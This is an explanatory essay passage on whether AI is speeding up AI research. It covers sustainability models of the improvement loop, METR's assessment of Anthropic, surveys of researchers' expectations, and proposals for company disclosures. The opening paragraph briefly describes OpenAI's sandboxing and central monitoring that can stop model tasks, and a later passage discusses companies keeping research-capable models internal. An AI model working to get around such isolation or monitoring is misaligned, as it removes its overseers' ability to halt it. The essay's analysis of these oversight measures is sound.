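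Before OpenAI used Astra more widely inside the company, it improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitoring system that can stop the models' tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A High rating therefore creates extra work for a company, which is some reason to think that OpenAI didn't give Astra the rating just for publicity.

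### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's compute has kept growing, so METR's finding doesn't show whether progress would still speed up if that growth stopped.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate this in September 2026. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for still better ones in two ways. They use up easy ideas or open up new ones, and they make models more capable, which helps the research. Acceleration sustains itself if

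a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent and researchers get no extra help from AI. The second term measures the help from AI. In it, c is the percentage gain in capability from a 1 per cent rise in efficiency, and b is the percentage increase in the pace of improvement from a 1 per cent rise in capability. The total has to exceed 1 because efficiency grows by a larger percentage each year only if the pace of improvement rises by a larger percentage than efficiency does. If a is 0.6, for example, the second term has to exceed 0.4.

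Cunningham and colleagues then express the condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that each extra point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since the first coding agents came out. On these figures the loop is too weak to sustain itself, although they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

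The difference between 9 and 15 per cent compounds. Research productivity doubles every eight points at 9 per cent a point, and every five at 15 per cent. Over 15 points, roughly a year's progress at the recent pace, it would rise about 3.6-fold at the lower rate and about eightfold at the higher one. The gains at 9 per cent are large, but AI would improve the search for new ideas more slowly than those ideas became harder to find.

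Naam also concluded in September that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. He calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger, compared with about 1.6 times on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

If Naam accepted the 15 per cent threshold, his estimate would imply that the present loop adds only about 1.5 to 3 per cent per point, and that a year's progress makes research 1.25 to 1.6 times as productive. If he accepted the 9 per cent figure, he would have to think that ideas get harder to find three to six times as fast as Cunningham and colleagues assume. So the disagreement can only be about how much a more capable model helps research, how quickly good ideas run out, or both.

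Naam's essay gives reasons to doubt both points. He stresses diminishing returns and how much worse models do on real research tasks than on benchmarks. The 9 per cent figure comes from reports about engineers, who may write code several times as fast while the research around it speeds up only a little. Naam sees real progress in AI that helps researchers and in strong models that improve smaller ones. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously one day, but doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

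METR's finding fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate better than Naam's. If a year's progress raised research productivity by only 25 to 60 per cent, it is hard to see how AI could have caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace by October. But if much of that doubling was catching up, his figure is easier to believe. Both calculations came out before METR's assessment, so neither used its data.

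The staff polls offer a simple way to check whether the loop meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Staff reported twice the gain with the newest internal model that they had reported with Mythos 5. If productivity really doubled between those two models, and the newer one is fewer than five points ahead on Epoch's scale, the loop would already meet the condition. If it is eight points ahead, the loop is as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Anthropic knows the difference in scores, but the polls are too unreliable for anyone to draw a conclusion from it.

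Cotra is more worried. She argues that the speed-up could compound, because better models make researchers faster and faster researchers make better models, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress from accelerating over the next 12 months, which removes one reason to dismiss her extrapolation. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The extrapolation also assumes that progress will keep accelerating, and one year of data can't show whether it will.

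### What AI researchers expect

The most detailed study of researchers' views is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. They were asked whether AI would automate AI research, how that might unfold, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

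Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a project, and finally carries out whole cycles of research. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how soon. Those at the leading companies were more inclined than academics to expect explosive growth. The company researchers can see more of the evidence, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build these systems, so the difference doesn't show which group is right.

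Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, usually because a company would not want to speed up its competitors. Only a fifth expected a public release. The prediction that companies would keep such models internal has already partly come true. A year later, METR got its highest estimate for Anthropic by counting models that the company had not released. But OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, and participants in ten of the interviews had mentioned the need for revenue as a reason to release models.

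A study like this can show which arguments researchers find persuasive, but not how common each opinion is. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited many of them because they had written about the subject or another participant had suggested them. Claude, an AI system, also sorted the answers into categories for some of the figures. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR describes, so some participants may have changed their minds.

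The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a larger panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, or 2047 among forecasters with strong records. These dates are much later than the AI Futures Project's, but the institute set a demanding standard: AI has to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. AI research could speed up enormously before AI met that standard in all the other occupations. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute also thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

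### What the companies could publish

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from companies with an interest in how people interpret it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR did its assessment, and investors may pay more for a company whose products improve faster every year. But admitting to dramatic acceleration gives governments a reason to regulate a company, and may also require the company to take costly precautions under its own rules. Because companies have motives both to overstate and to understate the acceleration, outsiders can't correct for those motives by assuming that companies always exaggerate.

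An outside evaluator helps only if it sees the important data and can tell others what it found. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic and reached its own conclusions, but readers can't check most of its reasoning. Anthropic could give several independent groups the same access to check one another's analysis, while still keeping its methods secret.

Much of the most useful information would not reveal how the models work. Each company could publish:

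- **Scores for every major model, with dates.** These should include unreleased models and come from a set of benchmarks fixed in advance. If AI had raised the pace once, the scores would keep rising at the new rate. If the loop were getting stronger, each half-year would bring a larger gain than the last.
- **The growth of training compute over the same period.** METR's most important claim about causes is that compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and outsiders could then test it.
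- **The share of technical advances that came from AI.** Cunningham and colleagues ask for this. It would mean more than a share of tasks, because a company may carry out thousands of tasks for each advance that improves its models.
- **A check on the automation ratings.** People from outside the company could rate a random sample of its research work and compare their ratings with the model's.

The companies would also need to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide their research spending, which would help to estimate r more precisely. With several years of such data, economists could replace the 9 per cent estimate, which rests on what engineers say about their own speed, with one based on what the research achieved. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and say where it stands against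 its threshold.
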